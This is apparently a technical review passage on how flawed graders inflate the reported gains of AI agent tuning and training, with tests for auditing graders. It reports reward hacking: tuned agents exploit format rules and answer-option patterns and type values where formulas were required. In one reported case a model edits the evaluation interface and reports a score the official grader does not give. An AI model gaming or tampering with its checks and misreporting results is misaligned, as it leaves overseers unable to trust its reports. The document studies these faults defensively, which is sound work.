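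| DocVQA | near-exact wording | +14.1 | +15.5 | −0.7 |
| SearchQA | exact wording | +9.1 | +6.4 | −0.1 |
| HotpotQA | exact wording | +6.7 | +12.6 | +5.5 |

On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, Luna's original prompt scored 11.5 percent under the released grader and 80.3 percent under the repaired one, so the released grader credited only about one in seven of Luna's right answers. The single rule beat the tuned prompt because it left fewer answers that the grader couldn't read. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 96.5 percent before tuning, presumably because it already wrote bare integers, and tuning did not raise its score.

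The OfficeQA gain came from restoring a missing instruction. The official benchmark tells agents to answer with a bare value, but the version released with SkillOpt-Lite omitted this instruction. Tuning added an equivalent one, and Luna's score rose by 21 points. The original and tuned agents scored 61.0 and 60.9 percent when both had the official instruction.

Repairing the graders cut the median gain from 17.6 to 0.8 points on the eight benchmarks where Zeng and colleagues had found a shortcut. This is strong evidence about these benchmarks, but it doesn't show that 95 percent of all gains from tuning come from flaws in the graders. On the other four benchmarks, they found no shortcut to repair, and the median gain was about 10.6 points. The audit also concentrated on unusually large gains.

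The same tuned prompt can also improve format and substance in different proportions in different models. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, repairing the grader reduced GPT-5.4 nano's gain from 23.3 to 5.8 points, DeepSeek's from 13.6 to 7.6, and Luna's from 6.7 to 5.5. By Lyu's definition, the format shares were 75, 44 and 18 percent. The three models' gains were similar under the repaired grader, although their reported gains differed by a factor of more than three.

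### Tuning again with the repaired graders

To see what tuning would have produced with a better grader from the start, Zeng and colleagues reran several methods using the repaired graders throughout. The text-editing methods gained at most 1.9 points on OfficeQA and SpreadsheetBench, except for a 5.8-point gain with DeepSeek on SpreadsheetBench.

The exception arose because the repaired grader recalculated workbooks in LibreOffice, which doesn't support some spreadsheet functions. An agent could gain about 6 points by avoiding those functions or by typing in numbers. The size of the reward also affected what tuning kept. All eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with GPT-5.4 nano discovered typing in numbers when it added about 30 points, but only 2 of 12 newly tuned prompts preserved the behavior when it added about 6, or two to three of the 39 validation tasks.

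Even after the repair, the grader compares only values, although the instructions for 151 of the 281 test tasks require a formula. An agent can pass these tasks by typing the computed number, which is why AHE, a harness-editing method, gained 11 to 13 points on them with DeepSeek and Luna but only 3 to 4 points on the rest. Someone who asked for a formula would get a cell that doesn't update when the data changes, so the higher score may reflect worse work.

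### Simple improvements that are real

A gain from tuning can be real even if adding one sentence to the prompt reproduces it. PUPA tests whether an assistant protects a user's private details when it passes a request to an outside model. Zeng and colleagues added an instruction to replace such details with general descriptions or placeholders while keeping the request complete. This raised GPT-5.4 nano's score from 73.6 to 92.9 percent, slightly above the 91.9 percent from full tuning. They found no shortcut in the benchmark, and the instruction describes what a user would want the assistant to do. Nine of the 27 cases behind the 90 percent figure come from benchmarks with no known shortcut.

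The single-sentence test can also fail to reproduce a false gain. LiveMathematicianBench asks for the strongest provable statement, and some questions include an option saying that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. That option is the right answer in all 85 questions where it appears. The tuned skill used this pattern and included wording that made models more likely to use it. A one-sentence version recovered at most about half of the gain because models often ignored it. With the sentence, the three models chose the option in 4, 54 and 27 percent of those questions. With the longer skill, which gave a reason and repeated the advice just before the answer, they chose it in 67, 86 and 92 percent.

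Retrieval provides the clearest examples of real improvement. On HoVer, where the agent must find several Wikipedia articles to check a claim, one rule recovered 43 and 41 percent of the gain for two of the models. It recovered 91 percent for DeepSeek, but the rule is a sensible way to search, since it tells the agent to look for the specific articles it still lacks. On HotpotQA, tuning with the repaired grader again produced gains of 3.5 to 8.9 points with the method GEPA, and the share of supporting articles that the agents' searches found rose by about 10 points.

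IFBench uses code to check whether a model follows instructions. Unlike on the benchmarks with shortcuts, the gains from tuning on IFBench grew when Zeng and colleagues graded outputs more strictly, using only the model's original response. This counts against the idea that tuning had merely exploited a lenient checker. However, the gains were only 2.7 to 3.8 points under the released grader, about the size of the noise in a single run, so they are less certain to be real than the HotpotQA improvement.

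### When AI agents train other models

AI agents can also choose training data, write the training code and decide which trained model to keep. *Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents six such tasks and a limited budget. On ALFWorld, one agent raised another model's score from 5.97 to 93.28 by training it on examples and then using reinforcement learning on fresh attempts in the environment. On DeepSearchQA, a search task, the gain was 2.75 points, which was within evaluation noise.

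An ALFWorld attempt succeeds only if the agent reaches the household goal, so a better-worded final answer can't explain the improvement. Some of it could come from learning to issue valid commands, which the model needs to do anything in the environment. On DeepSearchQA, there is no clear improvement to attribute to either format or search skill. With the same harness, replacing the language model that directed the training raised the improvement on interactive tasks from almost nothing to 78 points.

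*What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,338 runs in which such an agent had ten hours to improve a small model. It distinguished repairs within a training strategy, such as correcting a data format or a learning rate, from changes of strategy, such as switching from imitation of worked examples to reinforcement learning or switching to a new source of data. Only 74 of the 3,557 transitions between consecutive training experiments, or 2.1 percent, changed the strategy.

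Fixing the output format often worked well at first. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, one agent raised its score early by matching its training examples to the format the benchmark required. It then trained several more variants, most of which scored about the same. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the agent used its first round of training to fix the output format, then ran five more rounds of the same kind.

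Lim and colleagues restarted three such runs from a point partway through, told the agent to switch to a named alternative that included reinforcement learning, and gave it the time the original run had left at that point.

| Benchmark | Agent's own continuation | After the instruction to switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 47.76% | 65.20% |
| HumanEval | 52.0% | 62.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

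On AIME, four hours of training had taught the model to write answers the grader could read, but none was correct. Four more rounds of training left the score at zero. In the score equation, raising r doesn't raise the score when c is zero. The higher scores after the switch are better evidence of new ability than gains from another formatting repair would be, although the rewards may also have improved the format further.

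The comparison is limited to one run per benchmark. Lim and colleagues chose the branch points and the alternatives after seeing how the original runs had ended, and the AIME result allowed eight tries per problem. Still, merely telling the agent to reconsider didn't have the same effect. In all three repeats with that instruction, the agent kept imitating examples, and its scores were close to the original ones or lower. Adding a separate evaluator agent didn't change strategies either. In three other runs, the training agent adopted all 22 of the evaluator's suggested repairs but none of its 21 suggestions for a different strategy.

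*AutoRL* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a system where several agents manage reinforcement learning together. In one run, the agents generated 131 candidate changes and deployed 20 plans. Some candidates proposed new learning rules, but the improvements came from tuning parameters, repairing faults and refining rewards. The agents could also repair the grading that supplied the training signal, so their grader could change.

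An agent that can edit the grader may also inflate its own score. Lim and colleagues saw this in preliminary runs with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, some of which included changes to the official evaluation interface. In one AIME run, the agent reported 13.3 percent from its own evaluation, but the official score was zero. Keeping the grader where the agent can't edit it prevents this tampering, but the agent can still learn the grader's quirks.

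### Repairs that let the agent work

Some formatting fixes remove real obstacles. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment where AI agents can change another model's training data, training settings and harness. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used it to improve a model on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. An early version of the trained model wrote malformed tool calls. A later version, trained on 227 example trajectories, used the tools more reliably. On 30 development tasks with the same harness, it scored 60.0 percent, compared with 34.4 percent for the untrained model.

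The 25.6-point gain may reflect better programming as well as more reliable tool use, since the example trajectories contained whole solutions, not just correct tool calls. The grader tests the repaired software, so a neater final message can't make a broken program pass.

Repairing a harness can raise an agent's score even when the model stays the same. Meng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 improve an existing harness for Terminal-Bench. Opus read the logs and found that agents could stop when their output was cut off, accept a claim of success without checking it, or shut down background services that the task needed. It changed the harness to continue after a cut-off, require checks before finishing, and keep those services running. The score rose from 30.3 to 40.8 percent, and the number of tasks solved on all three attempts rose from 15 to 26 out of 89.

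This gain is larger than Zeng and colleagues found on the same benchmark. Their best tuning method added 1.0 point for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 3.6 for Luna. Both results can be right, because Opus started with a harness that had several serious faults, and repairing them could help with many tasks at once. But the comparison probably favors Opus, which saw the test tasks while it worked, whereas Zeng's agents were tested on held-out tasks. The Opus experiment was also run only once.

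Sometimes the obstacle is a single setting. On ALFWorld, two harness-editing methods gained 16 to 32 points with DeepSeek and Luna. The original harness kept only the last two steps of the agent's history, and when Zeng and colleagues changed only this setting, the score rose 29 points. This is a real improvement in the system, because an agent that can't remember which cupboards it has searched will waste steps searching them again. But it is little evidence that the tuning method works, because most of the gain would disappear in a comparison with an untuned agent that kept its full history.

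A length limit had a similar effect in one of the runs Lim and colleagues analyzed. Two trained versions of a model had solved 1 and 2 of the 30 AIME problems. The agent noticed that a configuration file limited each response to 2,048 tokens, and after it corrected the limit, each version solved 7. More training could not have fixed this, and reading the cut-off answers more leniently would probably not have helped much either, because the model needed room to finish its reasoning.

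The format of training data can also damage a model's ability, even when the grader is not at fault. In another experiment by Meng and colleagues, an agent preparing training examples for Terminal-Bench merged a model's reasoning into the text of its replies. Models trained on this data learned to skip the reasoning and scored between 3.4 and 5.6 percent in development tests, even as the number of examples grew from 45 to 1,691. Keeping the reasoning separate brought the score back to 10.1 percent. The final official score was 7.9 percent, still below the untrained model's 10.5 percent.

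A summary score can't distinguish any of these cases from a grading artifact. Meng and colleagues' index is the share of the gap to a perfect score that an agent closes, averaged over five benchmarks. On AIME, Opus 5 raised the score from 31.7 to 97.8 percent, closing 97 percent of the gap. But in Zeng's audit, one rule about answer format raised Luna's AIME score from 11.5 to 69.3 percent, which would count as closing 65 percent of the gap. The submitted AIME harnesses in *RSIGym* also combined several sampled answers, so part of their gain may come from more attempts.

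### What a transfer test has to change

Developers often guard against overfitting by testing the final system on questions they did not use for tuning. Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, built this safeguard into a research system called Arbor. One agent keeps a tree of ideas, results and lessons, and other agents each test one idea in a separate copy of the code. These agents can use a development set freely, but Arbor accepts a change as the new best version only if it also does better on a held-out test set. Across six tasks in model training, harness engineering and data synthesis, Arbor had the best held-out results, with an average relative gain more than 2.5 times that of Codex and Claude Code.

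This is a sensible defense against changes that suit only the development questions, but it weakens each time the system uses the test set to decide what to keep. If the evaluation noise were 4 points, as on Terminal-Bench, the best of ten equally good candidates would score about 6 points too high on average. Jin and colleagues limit the problem by forbidding agents from using the test set to come up with ideas, but they still define the goal as returning the candidate with the highest test score. A third set not used for selection would give a less biased estimate.

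Held-out tasks also can't expose a flaw in the grader if the same grader scores them. The SpreadsheetBench gains of about 30 points were on held-out tasks, but the grader treated every formula as empty there too, so the rule about formulas worked just as well.

Testing with another model has the same weakness. The tuned AIME prompt that Zeng and colleagues tested was written for GPT-4.1 mini. It added 55.3 points to GPT-5.4 nano's score and 39.5 to Luna's, but only 1.8 and 2.5 points when the grader accepted equivalent answers. A format habit can transfer well between models because the benchmark applies the same rules to each of them.

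The test therefore has to change the feature that may have produced the gain. A suspected format effect can be tested with a grader that accepts other forms of a right answer. LiveMathematicianBench needs different questions, because grading by meaning would still give credit for choosing the suspicious option. On the 60 test questions without that option, the tuned skill changed the three models' scores by −1.7, 0.0 and −1.2 points. The margin of error is about 5 points, so the skill may have helped slightly on these questions, but not by anything close to the original 27 to 37 points.

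A change that fails to transfer may still be useful. Restoring an agent's history does nothing on a benchmark whose harness already keeps it, and repairing malformed JSON calls does nothing where agents write calls in another format. In such cases, it helps to measure the agent's work directly, for example by counting valid tool calls or checking whether the agent found the documents it needed. The HotpotQA improvement remained under a more lenient grader, and the agents also retrieved more of the supporting articles, which rewording answers could not cause.

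## How to test whether a grader responds to substance

Developers can find most of the faults described so far without building a new benchmark. They can give the grader material whose correct verdict they already know, or grade the same saved runs twice under different conditions. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman, 2026), a guide Hugging Face published in November, works through an example of building an evaluation. *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, gives the guide's main practical advice, which is to test the evaluation before running any model on it and to read the records of runs as well as the scores.

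The seven tests below detect different faults, so a grader that passes one of them can still fail another.

### Paired rewriting

To detect a grader that reacts to form, an evaluator can write each stored answer in two forms with the same content, grade both versions, and count the verdicts that change. The two forms should be ones that the agents actually use, such as an answer in a sentence and the same answer in a box.

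Here is an example with invented numbers. A grader marks 200 answers in each form, crediting 96 in form A and 84 in form B:

| | Credited in B | Not credited in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credited in A | 81 | 15 |
| Not credited in A | 3 | 101 |

The verdict changes for 18 of the 200 answers, a flip rate of 9 percent. Of those changes, 15 go one way and 3 go the other, so the score shifts by 12 answers, or 6 percentage points. McNemar's exact test shows whether chance could explain the shift. If form made no difference, each changed verdict would be equally likely to favor A or B, like a coin toss. Eighteen coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 3 about 0.8 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.008), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

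The flip rate matters even when the score doesn't change. If the 18 changes had split nine to nine, the two scores would be equal, but 9 percent of the verdicts would still differ between the two forms. An inconsistent grader can produce that pattern without reacting to form at all, so it helps to grade form A twice and see how many verdicts change anyway. Small samples also make a difference between the forms hard to detect. With 50 answers and the same rates, about four verdicts would change in one direction and one in the other, giving a p-value of about 0.38.

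The test takes little work. A script can move an answer from a sentence into a box, and grading 200 answers in both formats takes 400 gradings. Dev and colleagues limited the number of model calls by using about ten answers per benchmark, so eight tests took 80 calls, but samples that small gave erratic results. Paraphrases and changes of length take more work because a language model has to write them and someone has to check that the content hasn't changed.

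Paired rewriting can't show which form received the right score. If only 80 of the 200 answers were correct, the grader would be too lenient with both forms. If the developer already knows which answers are correct, they can see whether form changes r (the share of right answers credited), w (the share of wrong answers credited) or both. Paired rewriting also doesn't test most of the protocol, because rewriting a final message doesn't change how the run ended.

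### Re-scoring stored outputs

A team can test whether a gain depends on the grader by applying a second grader to the saved outputs from before and after training and comparing the two gains. Lyu did this with an extractor that accepts either form of answer. The test needs no new training or outputs, and a program can run it on an ordinary processor. But it needs the full text of each response, so a team that saved only the extracted answers can't run it.

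The second grader must treat both versions alike. Lyu counts a response as wrong if the extractor finds no answer in it, because dropping such responses might raise the extractor's measured accuracy by excluding the hard questions. Reporting how often the second grader finds an answer in each version is also useful, as is trying a stricter and a looser setting. In Lyu's main result, changing the strictness moved the format share by at most 3.2 points.

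Some papers on search agents already publish enough to make a rough version of this comparison. In *ARBOR* (unrelated to the Arbor research system), Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 to search and reported both exact-match scores and accuracy under an LLM judge, averaged over four question sets. The table shows the gains over the same models when they were only prompted to use tools. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at one question, and ARBOR adds rewards for good search behavior.

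| Model and training | Gain, exact match (points) | Gain, LLM judge (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | +16.4 | +12.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARBOR | +18.2 | +16.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | +31.2 | +34.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARBOR | +33.2 | +38.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, GRPO | +23.6 | +25.6 |

For the smallest model, the format share is 27 percent with GRPO and 12 percent with ARBOR. The larger models gained more under the judge than under exact matching, so by this measure the wording of final answers explains none of their improvement. This is some of the most direct evidence on search agents, and it suggests a much smaller effect than Lyu found in question-answering models with 7 billion parameters.

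It doesn't rule out a large effect from protocol, though. Before training, the judge gave the 8B model 22.7 percent and the 4B model 43.6 percent. The larger model is unlikely to know less, so it was probably failing at something else, such as calling the search tool or finishing its runs. A second reader of the final answers can't tell whether training fixed such failures or improved the model's searching. The training also included a stage of imitating examples before reinforcement learning, so the gains don't come from reinforcement learning alone.

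Two graders can share a fault too. If both credit confident wrong answers, a gain from confident writing will survive the change of grader.

### The graded fraction

Liu proposes printing the graded fraction beside every score, which takes a few lines of code and no change to the tasks or the grading rule. A label such as "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have shown readers that grades were missing on HAL.

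The fraction of runs graded also limits how far the score can be from the one full grading would give. Suppose that, of 100 runs, the grader credits 40, rejects 40 and never receives 20. Grading all of them would give a score between 40 and 60 percent. Dividing 40 by the 80 graded runs gives 50 percent, which matches the full score only if the missing runs would have succeeded as often as the others. This method would also raise the score of an agent whose runs tend to break off on hard tasks. It is better to grade the missing runs, as Liu did, or to publish the range.

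A grader can also run and find nothing to grade, and these cases need to be counted separately. In the Hugging Face guide's example, an agent has to analyze measurements from a physics laboratory and save its results in a file. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b failed this task 13 times. It left no result file in 11 of those runs and got the analysis wrong in the other two. The score counted all 13 failures the same way, and only the records of the runs showed the difference.

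The 11 runs may not have been close to success, since an agent that never saved a file may not have finished the analysis either. But they need different fixes, such as a clearer instruction or more time, and a developer who saw only the score might have tried to improve the model's knowledge of physics instead.

A graded fraction of 100 percent shows only that the grader ran. It says nothing about whether the verdicts were right.

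### Wrong results that must fail and unusual ones that must pass

Tencent's Hy Frontier Team built this test into the training of UI-Mate, an agent that operates desktop software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In *UI-Mate* (2026), the team describes how it checks each task's grader before using the task for reinforcement learning. Let R be the grader, E₀ the starting state of the computer and E* a completed state prepared as a reference. The grader must satisfy

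R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1.

This catches a grader that credits an untouched computer or rejects its own reference solution. It can't catch a misunderstanding that the grader and the reference share, so the team adds two probes:

- A *hard negative* starts from a successful state and changes it into a plausible but wrong one. If the grader accepts it, the grading rule is too loose.
- An *alternative positive* completes the task correctly in a different way. If the grader rejects it, the rule is too strict.

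If a task asks for a three-page PDF report in a particular folder, a hard negative could be a PDF with the right name and location but the last page missing. An alternative positive could be the complete report exported from another program, so its contents differ slightly from the reference file. A grader that checks only the file name would accept both, and one that compares each file with the reference byte by byte would reject both.

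The team also makes each grader report a result for every requirement instead of a single pass or fail, because a grader can reject a hard negative for the wrong reason. When a probe fails, the team attempts a limited number of repairs to the task, which may change the setup, the reference, the grader or an ambiguous instruction. Every repaired task has to pass the original conditions and both probes again.

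Other benchmarks use simpler controls. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, requires every reference solution to score 1.000 and an agent that does nothing to score 0.000. An agent that does nothing also scores zero on *BankerToolBench* (2026), a set of investment banking tasks, because it produces no files to grade. These checks are worth running. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes, and it reports that faults in task setup or reward design can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100 percent in relative terms.

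The Hugging Face guide gives an example of a hard negative that reaches the right final number. The tasks use Raman spectra of graphene, which are graphs of the light that a sample scatters. The agent has to fit a curve to each peak and calculate a ratio that indicates how many defects the sample has. The guide describes a shortcut script that read the height of each peak without fitting any curves and got the expected ratio on all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks, so the guide adds checks on the fitted values for each peak.

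That repair makes sense if the laboratory needs the fitted curves, or if the shortcut would fail on messier data than the eight synthetic spectra. But it makes the grader stricter, so the natural next step is to test that the new checks don't reject an alternative positive, such as a sound fit made with a different curve-fitting method.

Most of the work is in designing and preparing the probes, since grading them doesn't require running an agent. Their main weakness is that they cover only the mistakes somebody imagined. Agents in training also make mistakes nobody expected, which is why the Tencent team also uses real runs to check its graders. Passing a few probes also leaves a grader's error rate uncertain. Even one that correctly rejected 30 wrong results could still accept nearly 10 percent of similar ones.

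### One formatting rule for the baseline

When a newly trained version scores much higher than the old one, an evaluator can look for a change of format that might explain the gain, add a single instruction about it to the old version's prompt, and run the old version again. In an invented example, the old version scores 40 percent, the new version scores 58, and the old version with the added instruction scores 52. The instruction has recovered 12 of the 18 points, or two-thirds of the gain.

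The test detects gains that a developer could have gotten by adding one sentence to the prompt. Zeng and colleagues used it to recover a median of 90 percent of the large gains they audited. They had a language model flag candidate instructions in the tuned prompts, then checked each one by hand. Training that changes a model's weights leaves no such text to inspect, so the developer has to compare outputs from the two versions and notice, for instance, that only the new ones end with a bare number.

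This takes more compute than re-scoring because the baseline has to run again, preferably several times so that noise doesn't dominate the result. It still takes far less than another training run.

The result can be misleading if the baseline often fails to follow the rule, because a gain from format can then be mistaken for a gain in substance. Reporting how many of the baseline's outputs followed the rule helps with this. If only 45 percent did, the remaining gain may still be mostly format. The opposite mistake is possible if the rule also improves the substance of the baseline's outputs. Re-scoring the same outputs with a grader that accepts either format can check for this. If the rule adds 12 points under the old grader and none under the new one, it improved only the format.

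### Human labels on a random sample

Comparing the grader's verdicts with human judgments is the broadest test, because it can reveal strictness, leniency and faults nobody thought to look for. Evaluators should draw runs at random from both the passes and the failures. The human judges should see neither the grader's verdict nor the model's name when they decide whether the agent did the task.

Wattamwar and colleagues recommend at least 100 labeled examples and a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.6 before trusting an LLM judge. This is a reasonable minimum, but a judge that is very sensitive to format can meet it. Suppose people mark 50 of 100 answers right and 50 wrong, and the judge rejects all the wrong answers but also rejects 20 of the right ones because of their format. The judge and the people agree on 80 answers, and they would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is exactly 0.6.

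That judge rejects 40 percent of the correct answers. If training teaches the agent the judge's preferred form, so that the judge credits 95 percent of them, the score rises from 30 to almost 48 percent even though the agent solves no more tasks. A single kappa from the old version would not reveal this. To compare two versions, a developer therefore needs a sample from each, with r and w reported separately. With 50 correct answers, of which the judge credits 30, the 95 percent interval for r runs from about 45 to 74 percent. A sample of 100 labels is therefore enough to find a serious fault but too small to measure a minor one.

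Human grading is expensive, especially when one label requires reading a long run, and people make mistakes. *BankerToolBench* therefore compares its automated grader with a second human grader, and reports that the automated one matches human grades more consistently. A second human is a better standard than perfect agreement, which two people rarely reach. But this comparison can't show that the human grades are free of the grader's preferences, because bankers and the grader would also agree if both favored a polished spreadsheet.

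Labelers also need to see enough of the run. In *Claude's new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026) used conversations from an apartment leasing assistant to test Anthropic's new software for building and checking graders. He complained that it asked him to validate judgments without enough context. A labeler who sees only the agent's closing message can't tell whether the agent booked a viewing. If that message misled the grader, it may also mislead the labeler into approving the grader's mistake.

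A judge's agreement with human labels on ordinary answers doesn't show how a change in format will affect its grades. Dev and colleagues make this point about small validation sets in particular. Human labels and paired rewriting therefore work best together.

### A pinned grader and a published re-grade

Maintainers should report each score with the exact versions of the grader and task data that produced it. For an LLM judge, that means the dated model version, prompt, sampling settings and the code that parses the verdict. When any of these changes, maintainers should regrade the saved runs and publish the change in score for each task. This shows which changes in scores or rankings come from the grader alone.

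A comparison of two graders has to count the verdicts that changed in each direction. If a new grader turns 12 failures into passes and 10 passes into failures, the number of passes rises by only two, although 22 verdicts have changed.

A re-grade can go wrong, so Liu recommends that the software stop when too many replayed tool calls return something different from the original run. A user has proposed adding such a limit to τ²-bench as an option. It also helps to check whether the re-grade reproduces a known result. Liu's installation of one version of the τ²-bench grader gave Claude Opus 4.5 a pass rate of 24.74 percent on the banking tasks, which matched the official figure.

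Recording a version takes almost no effort, and re-grading only requires running the grader on the saved runs. Re-grading isn't always possible, though, because old runs sometimes lack information that the new grader needs, and a company may withdraw the model that served as judge. In those cases, it is more honest to report old and new results separately than to combine them in one column. τ²-bench did this with its 2.0.0 release, which lists them on separate tabs with a warning not to compare them. For archives that people have already downloaded, Liu suggests including a machine-readable list of known errors in the dataset itself, so that the corrections are distributed with the data.

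Pinning keeps a grader constant, and a faulty grader stays faulty. The practice makes scores comparable over time without making them correct.

### Strict or lenient

Some of these tests will show that a grader rejects correct answers, and the obvious fix is to make it more lenient. How much this helps depends on how many tasks the agents solve. The table uses the score equation to compare two hypothetical graders. The strict one credits 80 percent of right answers and no wrong ones. The lenient one credits every right answer and 10 percent of wrong ones.

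| Tasks really solved (%) | Strict score (%) | Lenient score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8 | 19 |
| 50 | 40 | 55 |
| 90 | 72 | 91 |

On a hard benchmark, the lenient grader nearly doubles the score because it has so many wrong answers to accept by mistake. On an easy one, its score is almost exact, while the strict grader's is 18 points too low. The two errors are equal in size when the agent solves a third of the tasks. So a benchmark that starts with a strict grader may need a more tolerant one as agents improve.

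The case for strictness is stronger in training, because a grader that never credits a wrong answer should slow learning without reversing it. A lenient grader may accept a response that hedges between two answers or gives none, and training then makes such responses more common. LLM judges used to provide rewards have sometimes credited responses that had no real content.

Developers can make a grader lenient about form and strict about content. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends that a grader accept every solution the task statement allows and check each stated constraint, and that developers publish how often it rejects correct work. If the correct enrollment count is 90, such a grader would accept "90 participants" and reject "90 or 95".

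This is the better policy, although it can't remove format entirely, because a grader still has to identify the agent's final answer. If a response mentions 95 in the middle and 90 at the end, something in its form has to show that 90 is the final answer. A clear, simple submission rule, stated in the task and tested with alternative positives, is better than leaving a judge to infer which answer is final.

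### Whether format should count

One can object that this approach treats format as a nuisance, even though following a format is a real skill. Some outputs have to be readable by a program, and an agent that ignores a user's instruction about format may ignore other instructions too.

The objection is right that following the required format is a valuable skill, but combining it with content in a single score hides information that users and developers need. Suppose agent A gets the content right on 70 of 100 tasks and presents 55 of those answers in the required format, while agent B gets 62 right and presents 60 of them in that format. A strict grader puts B ahead, 60 to 55, and a lenient one puts A ahead, 70 to 62. Someone who needs output for another program should choose B today, while someone who reads the answers should choose A. A developer might also prefer A, because one added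 instruction or a better parser may recover its 15 lost answers.

The three figures to publish are therefore the share of tasks with the right content, the share with the right form, and the share with both. Content and form are harder to separate when a tool call is malformed, because the error also keeps the agent from finding the answer. Counting valid tool calls separately shows how often this happens, but not what the agent would have found.

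The Evaluation Context Protocol, an open-source proposal by Wattamwar and colleagues, is designed for this kind of separation. It defines a standard way for a testing program to communicate with an agent, whatever software the agent was built with. After each step, the agent returns its visible answer, the tool calls it made with their arguments, and, for auditors, an explanation of its decisions. Each part can have its own checks, so an agent that reaches a correct answer through a forbidden tool call passes the check on the answer but fails the check on the tool call.

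One command checks whether an agent follows the protocol, which could expose a communication fault before anyone mistakes it for a lack of ability. Another checks the test file before any agent runs. Teams can also run the tests automatically whenever they change an agent, as they do with other software.

The protocol has two weaknesses. First, a test scenario fails if any of its checks fails, so a team that reports only the overall pass rate again reduces the results to a single number. Second, several existing adapters produce the explanation for auditors by just joining together the agent's reasoning text, which adds confident prose that could sway an LLM judge. Wattamwar and colleagues describe the protocol as experimental and say there is no evidence yet that it finds more defects than checking outcomes alone.

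### Before training, during it and before publication

Grader faults are easiest to fix before training starts, because every later step depends on the rewards. That is when to test the grader on reference solutions, agents that do nothing, hard negatives and alternative positives, and then on paired rewrites of a few hundred outputs from the untrained agent. A small pilot with human labels should also run before training. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) recommends both control submissions and a human pilot for LLM judges, and lists brittle or incomplete graders among the common flaws of current agent benchmarks.

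During training, the most useful habit is to record form and substance separately. In *ARBOR*, the basic reward is the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1, but an attempt in an invalid format gets −1. If 20 percent of attempts are invalid and the others average 0.5, the average reward is 0.2. If the agent then learns to avoid invalid output but its answers get no better, the average rises to 0.5. A chart of the reward would show rapid progress, while separate lines for the share of valid attempts and their average word overlap would show that only the share of valid attempts had risen.

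The team should also plot the graded fraction on that chart, because a sudden fall may mean that runs are ending in a way the grader doesn't recognize. It should regularly re-score saved outputs with a grader that doesn't supply the reward, and label a few new runs by hand, because error rates measured before training may no longer hold once the agent writes differently. If the team repairs the grader partway through training, it should record the new version and re-score earlier outputs with it. Otherwise, a jump in the curve could come from either the agent or the repair.

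Before publishing a gain, a team should re-score the outputs from both versions, try the one-rule baseline, and label a random sample from each version. The report should then give the graded fraction and the grader's version beside the score. Rerunning the reference solutions is also worthwhile if the tasks use the live web. In the audit of 150 failed computer-use runs, seven failures came from broken tasks that no agent could have passed, even with a lenient grader. Some of these tasks depended on dead search engines or on pages blocked by human-verification tests.

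In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI asks that reports explain how the evaluators checked for shortcuts in the task or scorer, and for refusals that obscure the behavior under test. Readers need this information because they rarely have a second measurement to compare with the first. According to research cited in the Hugging Face guide, 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs have a score from only one source.

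Some benchmarks keep their questions private so that models can't train on them, which makes the benchmarks harder for outsiders to check. The guide suggests protecting the questions but publishing the harness, the grading method and the reasons for the task design. It also cites an audit of Terminal-Bench in which replacing OpenAI's own harness, Codex, with another one lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The gap shrank when agents had more time for each task, so a report that omitted the time limit would have left out a likely cause.
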